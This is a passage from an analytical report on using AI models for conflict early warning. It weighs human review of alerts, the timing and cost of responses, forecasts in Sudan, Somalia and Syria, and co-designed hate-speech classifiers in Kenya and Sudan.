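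An overall error rate can hide this. Suppose half of the 16 true alerts concern attacks on farmers and half concern attacks on herders. The reviewer's contacts are all farmers, and she keeps 98 percent of the alerts about farmers and 82 percent of those about herders. She still keeps 90 percent overall, as the careful reviewer does, but she discards real warnings about herders nine times as often as real warnings about farmers. The event data may already miss attacks on herders, and if so, her review would widen the gap. Review can also narrow it, because an analyst who knows that attacks on herders are underreported can keep an alert that the data support only weakly.

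### Warnings that officials did not want

A reviewer, or an official above her, may believe an alert and still hold it back because it is politically inconvenient. The best recent evidence concerns El Fasher, a Sudanese city that the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) captured in October 2025. The UN human rights office concluded that at least 6,000 people died in the first six days of the massacre that followed.

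Nathaniel Raymond runs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, whose analysts combine satellite images with public reports. In *Written Testimony*, Raymond (2026) says the lab had concluded by July 2023 that a full-scale attack on the area was likely. The lab published nearly 70 reports during the siege and gave more than two dozen private briefings to officials from Britain, which led on Sudan at the UN Security Council.

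Raymond told a parliamentary hearing that the Foreign Office's atrocity prevention team took the warnings seriously, but that little action followed because ministers put relations with the United Arab Emirates first (International Development Committee, *UK response to atrocity and conflict prevention*, 2026). He described the UAE as the RSF's main military backer, which the UAE denies. *David Lammy 'Could Have Prevented Genocidal Massacre in Sudan'* (Sheera, 2026) reports that Raymond also claimed officials had told him of "significant private pressure" from the UAE.

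He says the government both softened the warning and withheld it. Its public statements urged restraint on both sides without saying that an attack was imminent. In April 2025 his team told the foreign secretary's senior staff that Zamzam, a large displacement camp near the city, was about to fall, but the government issued no public warning before it did.

Raymond drew on his team's own messages, notes and phone records, so his dates are probably accurate. His account of the ministers' motives is less certain, because he was an outsider and had pressed them for a different decision. Another, less political explanation comes from a witness who told a UK parliamentary committee that the embassy and the Foreign Office had no proper early warning system for Sudan. ICAI, the UK's aid watchdog, later found in a follow-up review that the Foreign Office was pursuing more of the options it had considered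 in a 2024 internal paper.

Gavin (2026) writes in *Failure to Act in Sudan (Again)* that the massacre was widely expected and that the warnings made no difference, so accuracy was not the obstacle. By June 2026 she feared the same would happen in El Obeid, another Sudanese city.

Myanmar is an older example. Matthew Smith, head of the human rights organisation Fortify Rights, told the International Development Committee that states took many years to acknowledge the genocide of the Rohingya. He thought the reasons were perhaps political, and said Southeast Asian governments had wanted to deal with the Myanmar military as if it were acting in good faith.

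A better model would do little about such cases, but separating the people who judge the evidence from those who manage the diplomatic relationship might help more. Raymond's lab took a step towards this in January 2024, when it turned down further funding from the US State Department so that it could warn independently. This allowed the lab to publish its warnings, but they did not save the city.

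### Green's case against required oversight

Green criticises rules that require human oversight for assuming that people can do it. Many people treat such oversight as the obvious safeguard. Tshilidzi Marwala, for example, writes in the United Nations University's *Preventing War Requires Smarter Tools and Stronger Governance* that AI tools for early warning must be "transparent, auditable and overseen by humans".

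He surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't perform the oversight role, for the reasons described above. Second, the requirement therefore makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty tool. A ministry might hesitate to buy a system whose alerts are false six times out of seven, but feel comfortable once the contract says an analyst checks each one. The developer then has less reason to improve the model. When a warning fails, the developer and the ministry can both blame the analyst.

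One could object that these are faults of bad review, and that an office can design review well and test it. The careful reviewer in the table more than doubles precision. Green accepts part of this argument and proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and get public approval for both before the system goes live.

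The disagreement is therefore about whether an office can get such evidence in advance. New outbreaks are too rare for a quick trial, but an office could test its reviewers on several hundred past alerts with known outcomes. It would disguise the places and dates so that nobody remembers what happened, then count how many true and false alerts the reviewers keep. It could also include deliberately wrong alerts, as Dratsch and colleagues did with mammograms. Reviewers couldn't phone local contacts about disguised cases, so the test would measure desk review but not what those contacts add.

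Green's objection still applies if the tool is bad enough. In the example, two out of three alerts are false even after careful review. A ministry that finds this unacceptable needs a better model or should not use one.

### Designing a better review

**Judging before seeing the score.** *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI's wrong advice if they had to decide before seeing it. Participants in the aircraft and pathology experiments also decided first, and they seem to have followed wrong advice less often than the radiologists, although the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. Deciding first may also make people stubborn. In Ming's small forecasting pilot, the worst forecasts came from people who formed a view before consulting the AI.

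Keeping the model's output from the reviewer would be harder in an alert office than in a hospital, because she knows from receiving an alert that the model has flagged the district. The office could mix flagged districts with an equal number of unflagged ones and ask her to rate them all without knowing which are which. This would double her reading, but she might also notice an outbreak of violence that the model has missed.

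**Recording reasons.** If an analyst writes down a reason for each override, a manager can later see whether she knew something or only had a feeling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that affect the strength of automation bias, but this doesn't prove that a form improves decisions. A form could even make them worse if the software asks for a reason only when she disagrees with the model. Agreeing then takes less effort, and the experiment with 2,784 people suggests that she will correct fewer errors as a result. Asking for one line whether she agrees or disagrees avoids this.

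According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations from the model can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. For example, links to the three news items about Karvane would let the analyst spot the duplicated brawl in a minute.

**Auditing dropped alerts.** Nobody hears about an alert that the reviewer rejects, so the office won't discover her worst mistakes unless it later checks what happened. The careful reviewer drops about 70 alerts a month, of which one or two are real. After one month, the office could estimate the share of true alerts she keeps, give or take about 15 percentage points. After a year, with 192 true alerts, the margin would be about four points. Dropped alerts are also fairly good evidence of whether a prediction was right, since usually nobody has acted on them and so prevented the violence. The office should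 separate the results by the group under threat and by whether the likely attacker has powerful friends, since an average would hide bias related to either. The audit will still miss attacks that nobody recorded.

**Limiting caseload.** Suppose the office has one analyst with 150 hours a month, enough to check 75 of the 114 alerts properly. If she picks the 75 at random and the rest go out unchecked, precision is 22 percent and recall 75 percent. If the office drops the rest instead, precision is 33 percent but recall falls to 47 percent. If she skims all 114, she might become the deferential reviewer, with precision of 17 percent. Checking 75 and sending out the rest unchecked gives higher precision than that, with recall only a few points lower. These figures assume that she works as well on the seventy-fifth alert as on the first. The office could also raise the alert threshold until the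 model sends only about 75 alerts. This should lose fewer real warnings than dropping 39 at random, if the model's higher scores mean higher risk.

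## Harms, delay and the choice of how much to automate

The figures for the careful and the distrustful reviewer give every false alert the same weight. But a false alert that sends a mediator to Karvane wastes a day and some fuel, while one that sends soldiers may get people killed. Even a correct alert can do harm if it reaches someone who wants to hurt the people it concerns. How much an office should automate therefore depends on who receives its alerts, what they are likely to do and how soon they must act.

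### The Somalia forecast of April 2026

On 1 April 2026 the International Organization for Migration (IOM), a UN agency, forecast that drought, flooding or conflict would force 304,362 people in Somalia to leave their homes by the end of June. *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* reports that IOM published this forecast, the first from an upgraded set of models, with reduced geographical detail. The article links this choice to a concern of Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at UNDP, that forecasts can draw unwelcome attention to newly vulnerable people. A map of the districts that thousands of people will soon leave would help an aid agency decide where to put water and tents, but an armed group could also use it to place roadblocks.

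IOM had published more detail before. Its *Somalia Movement Projections Dashboard* for the last quarter of 2024 let users look up expected movements by district. The article does not quote IOM's reason for the change, and protecting people may not have been the only one. IOM began tracking emergency displacement in 25 districts in February 2025, but its quarterly summary, *Somalia*, reports that a lack of funds reduced this to 15 districts and then to five. Data from so few districts may not have supported a detailed map.

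IOM's *Somalia Movement Projections Analysis* (2024) describes an earlier version of the model, which matched past displacement in each district to rainfall, food insecurity, violent events and other indicators. To project the next three months, it used a conflict forecast from CAST and a seasonal climate outlook to estimate displacement from conflict and from climate separately, then added the two estimates. If the conflict and climate forecasts are roughly right, the true figure should fall within the model's published range four times in five. If CAST fails to predict an offensive, the displacement forecast will probably leave out the people who flee it.

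On 20 April an IOM data scientist thought the new forecast might be only a few percent off. UNHCR's *Somalia Refugees and Internally Displaced People* (2026) later put new displacements from April to June at 217,000, and IOM's forecast was about 40 percent higher. UNHCR may not count displacement exactly as IOM does, and its monitors may have missed people.

The previous year's forecast matched the recorded figures less well. *Somalia* (2025), a bulletin from DG ECHO, the EU's humanitarian aid department, reported a projection by IOM and the Danish Refugee Council that the number of displaced people would rise by over 230,000 between April and June 2025. UNHCR recorded 76,000 new displacements in those months. The total cannot normally rise by more than the number of newly displaced people, so either the forecast was about three times too high or the monitors missed most of the displacement.

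### What review does about each harm

Scognamillo also warns that predictions of unrest, sound or not, will tempt some governments to crack down before anything has happened. If Karvane's interior ministry receives the alert, it might arrest the herders' leaders the day before market day. Human review reduces this danger a little by removing some false alerts, but it doesn't stop a repressive ministry from acting on a correct one. An analyst's endorsement may even make the arrests look more justified. An office would reduce the danger more by deciding in advance not to send the ministry such alerts.

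Human review does little to reduce the danger of exposing vulnerable groups, because the data exist whether or not anyone checks the alerts. Iazzolino, McGeer and Stremlau (2022), in *Seeing is Predicting*, a report on an Oxford workshop about acting ahead of conflict, warn that others could use such data to target groups or individuals. They cite Human Rights Watch's finding that the Taliban gained access to databases with detailed records of Afghan officials, police and soldiers after American forces left in 2021. Those were government records, but a warning system's list of local informants would be just as dangerous to the people on it. Review can also add to the exposure, because when the analyst phones the teacher in Karvane, she creates a record that connects him to a foreign monitoring office. She can remove names and villages from the alert before it goes out, but software can also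 blur locations and would do so every time.

Wasted aid is the harm that review is best suited to reduce, because a reviewer who rejects a false alert saves the cost of responding to it. The waste may be smaller than the forecast error. An agency that had prepared for all 304,362 people forecast in Somalia would have had supplies for about 87,000 more than UNHCR recorded, but the country had over three million displaced people who could have used them. The larger risk is that the supplies end up in the wrong district. Aid can also make a conflict worse, as Iazzolino and colleagues warn about acting on forecasts of violence in general. If food arrives only on the farmers' bank of the river in Karvane, the herders may conclude that the agency has sided with the farmers.

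Human review has mixed effects on panic. It prevents some needless alarm, but it also delays true alerts, and a family with one day to leave will probably travel less safely than a family with three. The advice in an alert may matter more than whether anyone reviewed it. "Violence is likely in Karvane" gives residents only a reason to be afraid, but they can act on "avoid the river crossing on market day".

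Surveillance is the harm that human review most clearly increases. The Soufan Centre, a New York non-profit that collects data for conflict forecasting, tries to get undercover access to group chats run by organisations that advocate political violence, because people say things there that they rarely say in public. Iazzolino and colleagues cite some critics who call the use of AI in humanitarian crises "surveillance humanitarianism". Software that counted threats in a chat and then deleted the messages would intrude less than an analyst who reads them all and keeps copies to justify her decision, though members of the chat could still object to both.

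People can plant false information to trigger alerts for their own ends. *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* reports the view of Jack Rooney, who runs the intelligence firm Aldebaran Threat Consultants, that disinformation campaigns are making social media less useful for prediction. Somebody who wanted to loot a village could post enough false reports of an approaching militia to trigger an alert, then wait for the residents to leave. An attacker could also trigger a dozen false alerts so that nobody believed the true one. As with other false reports, review by an analyst helps mainly if she has an independent source. If she relies on a single contact, the attacker only needs to deceive or threaten that person.

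### Minutes before an air strike

The Somalia forecast covered three months, so a day spent checking it would have done little harm. Sentry Syria, which the company Hala began developing in 2016, warned civilians of air strikes that were only minutes away. Before Sentry, volunteers watched the sky and passed on what they saw by walkie-talkie, and civil defence workers set off sirens by hand.

*Hala Systems Outcome Case Study* (Hale, Poulson and colleagues, 2023) describes how Sentry worked. Trained observers reported aircraft through a phone app, acoustic sensors listened for engines, and software searched news and social media. Algorithms checked the reports, combined sightings into a flight track, and estimated the likely target and time of arrival. The system sent warnings to phones, radio stations and sirens within seconds. Coloured lights in hospitals showed yellow for a plane 25 to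 50 kilometres away, red if the hospital was probably the target, and blue for a strike nearby, so that staff could expect casualties.

Hale and colleagues describe no step where a person approved a warning, so Sentry counts as fully automated, even though it depended on people to spot the planes. Hala applied human judgement earlier, by vetting and training the observers and monitoring their performance. Sentry also required several credible reports before it sent a warning, which gave some protection against a single false report.

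Sentry's warnings usually arrived 5 to 10 minutes before a strike, according to Nesta, a British innovation foundation. Hala Systems' *Milestone Four* (2016), the company's own report on the pilot, gives an average of 7.6 minutes. A three-minute human check would have taken about 40 percent of that time. Sentry later sent an average of 140 warnings a day, so a reviewer would have had to check one about every ten minutes.

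The Sentry pilot missed many strikes. In September 2016 it warned of an estimated 58 percent of air strikes in Idlib province, based on a small sample. A third of the attacks came between 7 pm and 6 am, when observers had trouble seeing aircraft. When one of the main observers was injured, the system went without that person's reports for several days.

False alarms were probably common as well. Over 60 days Sentry sent 6,410 separate warnings, while staff identified 286 attacks in Idlib, the province it mainly served. We can't calculate the system's precision from these numbers, because several warnings could concern one flight and, apart from one week of ceasefire, staff checked for attacks only in Idlib. But with over 20 warnings for every attack they found, many people must have taken shelter from planes that did not attack them.

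### Whether Sentry saved lives

Hala analysed casualties in Idlib and Eastern Ghouta in 2017 and 2018 and estimated that timely warnings reduced deaths from air strikes by 20 to 30 percent. It later used a more cautious 20 percent for 2019 and 2020. Hala also estimated that its Sentry system saved 106 lives and prevented 363 injuries during a grant period from August 2019 to December 2020.

The programme that gave the grant hired Hale and colleagues to assess it, but checking Hala's method was beyond the scope of their work. They rated the evidence on Sentry's rollout and use as strong, but that evidence cannot establish how many people would have died without Sentry. Later in the same case study, in an argument about the cost of bombing, they treat the 20 to 30 percent reduction as something Hala has demonstrated. Nesta repeats the range without giving a method. The figure appears in several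 documents but seems to rest on one unchecked analysis by Hala, which sold the idea to donors.

An independent check would have to account for other differences between strikes with and without a warning. Observers struggled at night, so strikes without a warning may have happened more often while people were asleep. If night strikes kill more people, part of Sentry's apparent benefit would be due to the time of the strikes.

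The survey firm Exigo interviewed 3,033 people in the area. Of those who received Sentry warnings, 89 percent acted on them, for example by finding shelter, warning others or looking for more information. Most users of its phone service believed it had reduced deaths and injuries. However, users who found the service useless may have unsubscribed, and people who survive a strike in a basement cannot know what would have happened to them upstairs. Eight minutes' notice plausibly saves lives, because people can reach a basement or get off the street, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

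Hurras, a child protection organisation that used Sentry in its schools, reported 75 alarms and 18 completed evacuations in the second half of 2021. Each time the software raised an alarm, a teacher who could see the classroom decided whether to get the children out or put them under their desks.

Hale and colleagues write that no source identified any downsides for Sentry's users, which seems inconsistent with their other findings. Some people who knew about Sentry avoided it because a warning would frighten them. Others stopped reacting after years of air strikes and frequent alarms. Some schools and clinics feared that the device would transmit their location and get them bombed. Sentry also gave no warning of artillery, mortars or missiles, so people could still be in danger when they had received no warning.

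### When an alert is worth sending

An alert is worth sending when its probability times the loss that acting on it would avert exceeds the cost of acting:

$$p\,L > C$$

Here $p$ is the probability of violence, $L$ is the loss the response averts if violence was coming, and $C$ is the spending on the response, such as fuel and wages, plus the risk of arrests, panic or exposure, which should also be counted. $L$ is usually less than the full damage from an outbreak, because responses often fail. If a mediator prevents one clash in three, $L$ is a third of the damage.

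Suppose a mediator's trip to Karvane costs $1,000 and the chance of a clash is 14 percent. The trip is worth making if, in the months when a clash was coming, it would prevent more than about $7,100 of harm on average. Most people would value one life far above that. Sending police could fail the same test, because $C$ would include the risk of provoking a fight.

The rule also shows when review is worthwhile. Out of 114 alerts, the careful reviewer removes 68.6 false alarms and loses 1.6 true ones. If $c$ is the cost of responding to a false alarm and $m$ is the net loss from an outbreak that a response would have averted, her review pays when

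$$68.6\,c > 1.6\,m \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{m}{c} < 43$$

An office should therefore keep her reviewing alerts if it considers a missed outbreak less harmful than about 43 false alarms. This ignores her salary and any delay. With the distrustful reviewer, who drops 11.2 true alerts, the limit falls to about 7 false alarms.

Her decisions also divide the alerts into two groups with very different probabilities:

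| Alerts | Number | Share that are true | Acting pays if the loss averted is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts, unreviewed | 114 | 14% | 7 times the cost |
| Alerts she forwards | 43.8 | 33% | 3 times the cost |
| Alerts she drops | 70.2 | 2.3% | 44 times the cost |

(The last figure is 44 and not 43 because it counts the whole loss averted, while $m$ leaves out the cost of the response.)

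How much to automate depends on how the cost of the response compares with the loss it could avert. A phone call to the peace committee costs almost nothing, so it may be justified even for alerts the reviewer would drop. Moving a camp of 5,000 people might avert a loss only ten times its cost, in which case the office should act only on the alerts the reviewer forwards. If the loss averted were five times the cost, responding to every alert without review would do more harm than good, and review would make the system worth using. Below three times the cost, even the forwarded alerts would not justify the response.

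The office could therefore send an alert at once, marked as unreviewed, to people who will respond with a phone call or a visit, and send the same alert to those who control troops or large budgets only after review. This also keeps unreviewed alerts away from the recipients who could do the most damage with them.

Delay lowers the limit of 43. If outbreaks are spread evenly over a 30-day forecast and the review takes one day, about one in thirty will happen before the alert goes out. About 0.5 of the 14.4 true alerts the reviewer forwards will then arrive too late, and the limit falls to 33. A two-day review like the one in Karvane lowers it to 27, and a week-long review lowers it to 14. For a monthly forecast, a prompt review remains worthwhile for expensive responses but not for cheap ones. Sentry had almost nothing to gain from review, because a false alarm meant a few minutes in a basement,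 a missed strike could kill a family, and a ten-minute review would have made most warnings useless.

The rule treats each alert separately, so it works less well for systems that send many. Each false alarm from Sentry did little harm, but people who had heard hundreds were less likely to run when they heard the next one, so later warnings prevented less harm. An automated system still needs people to check how residents respond over time and adjust the threshold.

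### What makes responses late

Removing human review saves a day or two, which matters less if the other steps take much longer. Many specialists believe that most of the delay comes after the warning. Tech and Social Cohesion's *AI can predict war. But will we act in time?* quotes a policy brief for the G7 in which Leonardo De Agostini and Michele Giovanardi write that "the biggest challenge is not detecting conflict". They blame institutional inertia, fragmented data-sharing and the weak integration of forecasts into diplomacy.

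The article's main example is Rhombus, a Silicon Valley firm that it credits with forecasting Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80 percent certainty. One correct forecast doesn't show how many wrong ones the firm made, and the article doesn't measure where time is lost.

El Fasher is stronger evidence, because Raymond's lab had judged a full-scale attack likely more than two years before the city fell. A faster model or analyst could have added little to that warning. The British government had received the warnings but, according to Raymond, had other priorities.

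In Somalia, the obstacle to responding was money, although the main threat was flooding rather than violence. On 22 October 2026, IOM warned that 874,319 people could be displaced between October and December, 92 percent of them by floods. Xinhua's *IOM warns Somalia floods could displace 874,000 people* (2026) reports that IOM needed $16.62 million to respond and had 14.4 percent of it, or about $2.4 million. IOM planned to build safe relocation sites and deliver shelter and clean water, but could not pay for most of this work.

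Doubt about the flood forecast cannot explain the funding shortage, because the shortage affected aid of every kind. Somalia's humanitarian response plan was only 36 percent funded, and the number of people receiving food aid had fallen from 1.1 million in January to about 600,000 in June. The funding cuts to IOM's tracking suggest that a lack of money also weakens the data for the next warning. Donors might still have doubted the forecast, with some grounds in the early figures. Xinhua's *Climate shocks, insecurity drive displacement in Somalia* (2026) reports that floods displaced just over 17,500 people in October, about 2 percent of the flood displacement that IOM had projected for the quarter. The UN humanitarian office still expected hundreds of thousands more by December.

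These cases probably overstate the role of politics and money, because they include only violence that somebody had warned about. When violence breaks out in a quiet district that no model or analyst had flagged, the analysis has failed, but the case never appears on a list of ignored warnings. Such failures are likely to be frequent, given how poorly models predict new outbreaks. The people who write about ignored warnings also often work for the organisations that issued them.

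To settle the question, researchers would need to study every outbreak in a region, including those nobody predicted. For each one, they would record when the first signs appeared, when an alert went out, when an official read it, when somebody approved a response and when help arrived. Iazzolino and colleagues found a significant lack of research on acting ahead of conflict. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace* reports that, four years later, organisers of the Data for Peace conference in Stockholm were still asking whether the field was closing the gap.

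The available evidence suggests that where officials or donors must approve a response, removing human review will rarely save enough time to matter. Agreeing on actions and funding in advance should save more time. Marie Wagner of the Global Public Policy Institute told the Oxford workshop that acting ahead of a crisis requires five things: data and forecasts, contingency plans with pre-agreed actions, funding, people willing to champion the approach and make decisions, and clear ways to deliver help. A better model would directly improve only the data and forecasts. Where residents can act on a warning themselves, as they did with Sentry, they do not need to wait for official approval, so they can use any time that automation saves.

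### Matching automation to the use

Iazzolino and colleagues give two examples that divide work between models and people differently. In Uganda, forecasters modelled possible election violence from past events so that medical supplies could reach high-risk areas beforehand. A false alarm there does fairly little harm, because unused bandages can be kept for later. In the Philippines, a typhoon forecast triggers aid automatically because that decision cannot wait, but village committees choose which households receive it because that choice requires knowing the families.

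The table applies the decision rule to these and other uses. The last column contains judgements, because nobody has tested these arrangements against one another.

| Use | Lead time | Cost of an error | Recipient | Suggested division of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air strike warning | 5 to 10 minutes | False: minutes in a shelter, and fatigue. Missed: deaths | Residents, schools, hospitals | Send automatically; people vet observers beforehand and check results afterwards |
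| Aid before a typhoon | Days | False: aid for undamaged homes. Missed: late help | Village committees | Automatic trigger; committees choose households |
| Mediator's visit to a tense district | Days to a month | False: a wasted trip. Missed: deaths | Mediators, peace committees | Send at once, marked as unchecked; recipients phone local contacts |
| Sending police or soldiers | Days to a month | False: arrests or a provoked clash. Missed: deaths | Ministries, peacekeeping missions | Review every alert; a named official decides |
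| Medical supplies before an election | Weeks | False: supplies in the wrong place. Missed: untreated injuries | Health and aid agencies | Model ranks areas; staff check the list |
| Displacement forecast | Up to three months | False: misplaced aid. Too much detail: exposure of people on the move | Aid coordinators; the public gets less detail | Model calculates; people review it and decide what to publish |
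| Choosing priority countries | One to four years | False: misdirected attention. Missed: no prevention work | Senior officials and diplomats | Model supplies a ranking; people analyse and decide |

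## Designing the tools with peacebuilders and affected communities

Before an analyst reviews an alert, other people have decided what counts as a threat, which examples to train the model on and which mistakes matter most. Co-design gives users and affected people a say in those decisions.

Suppose the peace committee in Karvane wants software that reads local social media for signs of trouble between farmers and herders. A co-design project could take seven steps:

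1. Agree on the problem. The committee decides that it needs to hear about calls to attack people and can ignore ordinary insults.
2. Define the categories. Farmers, herders and developers write down what counts as a call to attack, with examples and borderline cases.
3. Label examples. Several people read the same posts separately and mark each one.
4. Settle disagreements. They discuss the posts they marked differently and rewrite the definition if it caused the trouble.
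5. Train the model. The developers fit it to some of the labelled posts and hold back the rest.
6. Test it with users. The developers score the model on the held-back posts, and committee members look through its mistakes.
7. Revise it. The group adds new examples as people's language changes, and returns to an earlier step if the tool is looking for the wrong thing.

Build Up, a peacebuilding organisation, has used much of this procedure to make text classifiers, programs that sort writing into categories. Its classifiers pick out hostile posts but don't forecast violence. An analyst or a forecasting model can use the number of such posts as one input, though it is unclear how much this input adds. In *Understanding to intervene*, Hawke, Puig Larrauri and colleagues (2024) note that it is hard to establish whether hostile language online comes before physical violence or follows it.

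### Who took part in Kenya and Sudan

Build Up and datavaluepeople, a group of data scientists in Amsterdam, made one classifier for Kenya and one for Sudan. Cheboi, Hawke and colleagues (2026), who include people from both organisations, describe the work in *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis*. The six practitioners who took part in Kenya came from civil society, the media, groups concerned with content moderation, and two government bodies that work on peace and national cohesion. The five in Sudan included an investigator who uses public sources to document human rights abuses, consultants on elections and governance, and activists from youth movements.

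Each group chose what its classifier should look for. The Kenyan group chose affective polarisation, which Build Up's *The Kenya Polarization Footprint Results Report* (2025) defines as disliking and avoiding people because of their identity. A post that calls a whole ethnic group thieves is polarising in this sense, but an argument about taxes is not. The group divided the category into stereotyping, vilification, dehumanisation, calls to violence and deindividuation (treating people as interchangeable members of a group). The Sudanese group chose hate speech and adapted its definition to the war.

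The eleven professionals who judged the posts cannot represent two countries. Sharvari Bondre, writing for the Institute for Ethics in AI in Munich, objects that educated, tech-savvy people who are easy to reach often dominate participatory AI projects, which then claim to represent whole communities. The Kenyan posts themselves have some claim to be representative, because they apparently came from Build Up's wider study of social media feeds, for which it contacted 5,000 people chosen to reflect the population.

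One reply is that recognising coded abuse takes expertise that most residents lack, and that a mix of employers keeps any single institution's view from prevailing. These are good reasons to include practitioners, but they don't settle who should define the categories. A community that feels threatened by the state might want a say in what counts as polarising, and might not trust a group that includes officials to decide. *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), written for the CDAC Network, an alliance of organisations concerned with communication in humanitarian crises, advises project teams to identify marginalised groups at the outset, check repeatedly who is missing, and plan for people the system will affect who will never attend a workshop. In Karvane this could mean recruiting practitioners to label posts and asking herders and farmers separately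 to challenge the definitions.

### How the groups agreed on labels

At least three people independently labelled each post 0 if it was not polarising or hateful, 1 if it potentially was and 2 if it definitely was. They also ticked boxes for features such as vilification, and could mark a post for review if the definition didn't seem to fit. When they identified a post as polarising or hateful, the rest of the group checked it. Ties went to the lower score, so the labels are more likely to understate the amount of polarising or hateful content than to overstate it.

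After each round, the team measured agreement. For the three-point scale it used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement observed among the labellers and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. In the version the team used, labels of 0 and 2 count as a larger disagreement than labels of 0 and 1.

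The group discussed the most disputed posts online and updated the labels. Some posts went back into the next round for relabelling. Cheboi and colleagues recommend discussion over a majority vote because it makes people explain what they saw in a post. They don't report the alpha values, though, which makes the classifiers' scores harder to interpret. If trained practitioners often disagreed about the same post, no model could match their labels very closely.

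### "The wonderful ones"

The discussions could reveal coded hate speech. By the time of the project, for example, people in Sudan were using an Arabic expression meaning "the wonderful ones" as ethnic hate speech. A general classifier would not flag it because the words themselves are friendly. Cheboi and colleagues say that even a native speaker could miss the meaning without having followed the online conversation closely.

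Suppose a post reads "The wonderful ones are back in the market". Two labellers give it 0, for harmless, and a third, who has followed the argument, gives it 2. A majority vote would record the post as harmless, and a classifier trained on many such labels would learn to treat the phrase as harmless. If the labellers discuss the post, the third can show the others where the phrase came from and who it refers to, and they may change their labels to 2.

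The label can then determine whether an alert goes out. An office might send one when its classifier finds more than 50 hateful posts about a town in a week. If 35 posts are openly abusive and another 25 use the phrase, the office sends an alert only if the classifier recognises the phrase, because the count is 60 with those posts and 35 without them.

Adding the phrase to a list of banned words would not work nearly as well, because some people will still use it sincerely, perhaps about the nurses at a clinic. The classifier has to infer the likely meaning from the rest of the post. It also has to keep learning, because people change their coded terms to avoid detection. Cheboi and colleagues warn that a classifier may be out of date within months.

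### Scores on held-out posts

The teams labelled random samples of 10,633 Kenyan posts and 8,746 Sudanese posts, and held back roughly half of each for testing. They used labelled examples to adjust BERT-type models, which had already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. For scoring, they counted both the "potentially" and "definitely" labels as positive.

Hostile posts were rare in both samples, so accuracy alone is as misleading here as it is for predicting outbreaks of war. After two passes through the training data, the Sudanese model was 92 percent accurate on its validation posts but, judging by its other scores, had not flagged any post as hateful. The team limited training to five passes because the model performed best at that point and got worse with a sixth.

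The main measure was the F1 score, which is high only if precision $P$ and recall $R$ are both high:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The macro F1 in the table is the average of two F1 scores, one for hostile posts and one for all the others.

| Tested on | Model | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudanese posts | Co-designed model | 42.5% | 38.8% | 0.673 |
| | First general Arabic hate speech model | 28.9% | 26.3% | 0.606 |
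| | Second general Arabic hate speech model | 22.5% | 24.1% | 0.589 |
| | Keyword tool the practitioners used before | 13.1% | 9.9% | 0.527 |
| Kenyan posts | Co-designed model | 37.0% | 15.6% | 0.606 |
| | General polarisation model | 24.4% | 32.8% | 0.635 |
| | English-language polarisation model | 6.5% | 57.8% | 0.528 |

Macro F1 overstates how well all of these models detect hateful posts, because posts that are not hateful are easier to classify and count for half the score. A model that flagged nothing would score about 0.5. On hateful posts alone, the Sudanese model's F1 is about 0.41. It missed six in ten hateful posts, and more than half of the posts it flagged were not hateful.

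It still did clearly better than the alternatives. Cheboi and colleagues write that the numerical differences "are not significant", but they report no statistical test and seem to understate the differences. On the 355 hateful posts in the test set, its recall was 12.5 percentage points higher than that of the better general model, which is more than three times the standard error of the difference.

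It is less clear why the co-designed model did better. It was trained on posts about the war in Sudan, while the general models were trained on other Arabic text, so it might have done better whoever had labelled the posts. The test also favours it because the same five practitioners labelled both the training posts and the test posts, so its score partly measures how well it imitates their labelling.

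The project therefore made only a weak comparison between the Sudanese model and one built without participation. Two further tests, which the project did not run, would make the comparison stronger. To isolate the effect of participation, researchers could ask ordinary paid annotators to label the same posts using definitions written by developers, train a second model on those labels, and score both models against labels from Sudanese readers who had not worked on either. They could also score a large general language model, which an office might now try first because it needs far fewer labelled examples.

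In Kenya the co-designed model had a lower macro F1 than the general polarisation model. The test set contained 64 polarising posts. The co-designed model flagged 27 posts, 10 of them correctly, while the general model flagged 86, 21 of them correctly. With so few polarising posts, the gap in macro F1 could be due to chance, but the results provide no evidence that participation made the classifier better overall.

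Cheboi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that experts in both countries reduced misclassification. This is true of the Kenyan model if all mistakes count equally, since it made 71 and the general model made 108. But a model that flagged nothing would have made only 64. An office choosing between the Kenyan and general models would do better to weigh how harmful each kind of mistake is, as with alerts. The general model finds 11 more polarising posts but raises 48 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if missing a polarising post is more than about four times as bad as flagging a post wrongly.

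The paper attributes the weak Kenyan result to a shortage of examples, which is plausible. Only 70 of the Kenyan training posts were polarising, while the Sudanese training data had 349 hateful posts.

### The cost of labelling and the United States classifier

Three labels for each of 10,633 posts come to about 32,000 judgements. If the six Kenyans did all of them, they averaged more than 5,300 each. At 15 seconds a post, that would take each person about 22 hours, not counting discussion. The five Sudanese would have had nearly as many each, and they were reading about a war in their own country, sometimes just after an atrocity. Several participants found the work heavier than they had expected. Cheboi and colleagues advise future projects to limit session length and support participants' wellbeing.

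A serious objection to co-design is that it takes time, and the people with the most useful knowledge usually have other work. The CCCM Cluster, which coordinates the management of camps for displaced people, also asks in *How Much Participation is Enough* whether participation adds "yet another burden" for people who are already struggling.

Hawke and colleagues had earlier tried to reduce the labour. Their project examined how expressions of Christian identity on social media contribute to polarisation in the United States, so that local faith leaders could respond to it. They collected 8,954 tweets, starting from 20 influential accounts that ranged from conservative to liberal and from polarising to conciliatory. They also gathered 10,034 Facebook posts, starting from pages that used phrases common among Christians.

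The project needed two classifiers, one to find posts that refer to Christianity and another to find polarising posts. Labelling even a simple category like the first took a lot of judgement. Under the written guidelines, the word "church" was not enough to show that a post referred to Christianity, because other groups use it too, and a mention of Jesus might come from a Muslim. Labellers were to leave out doubtful cases, preferably by putting them in a separate "maybe" category.

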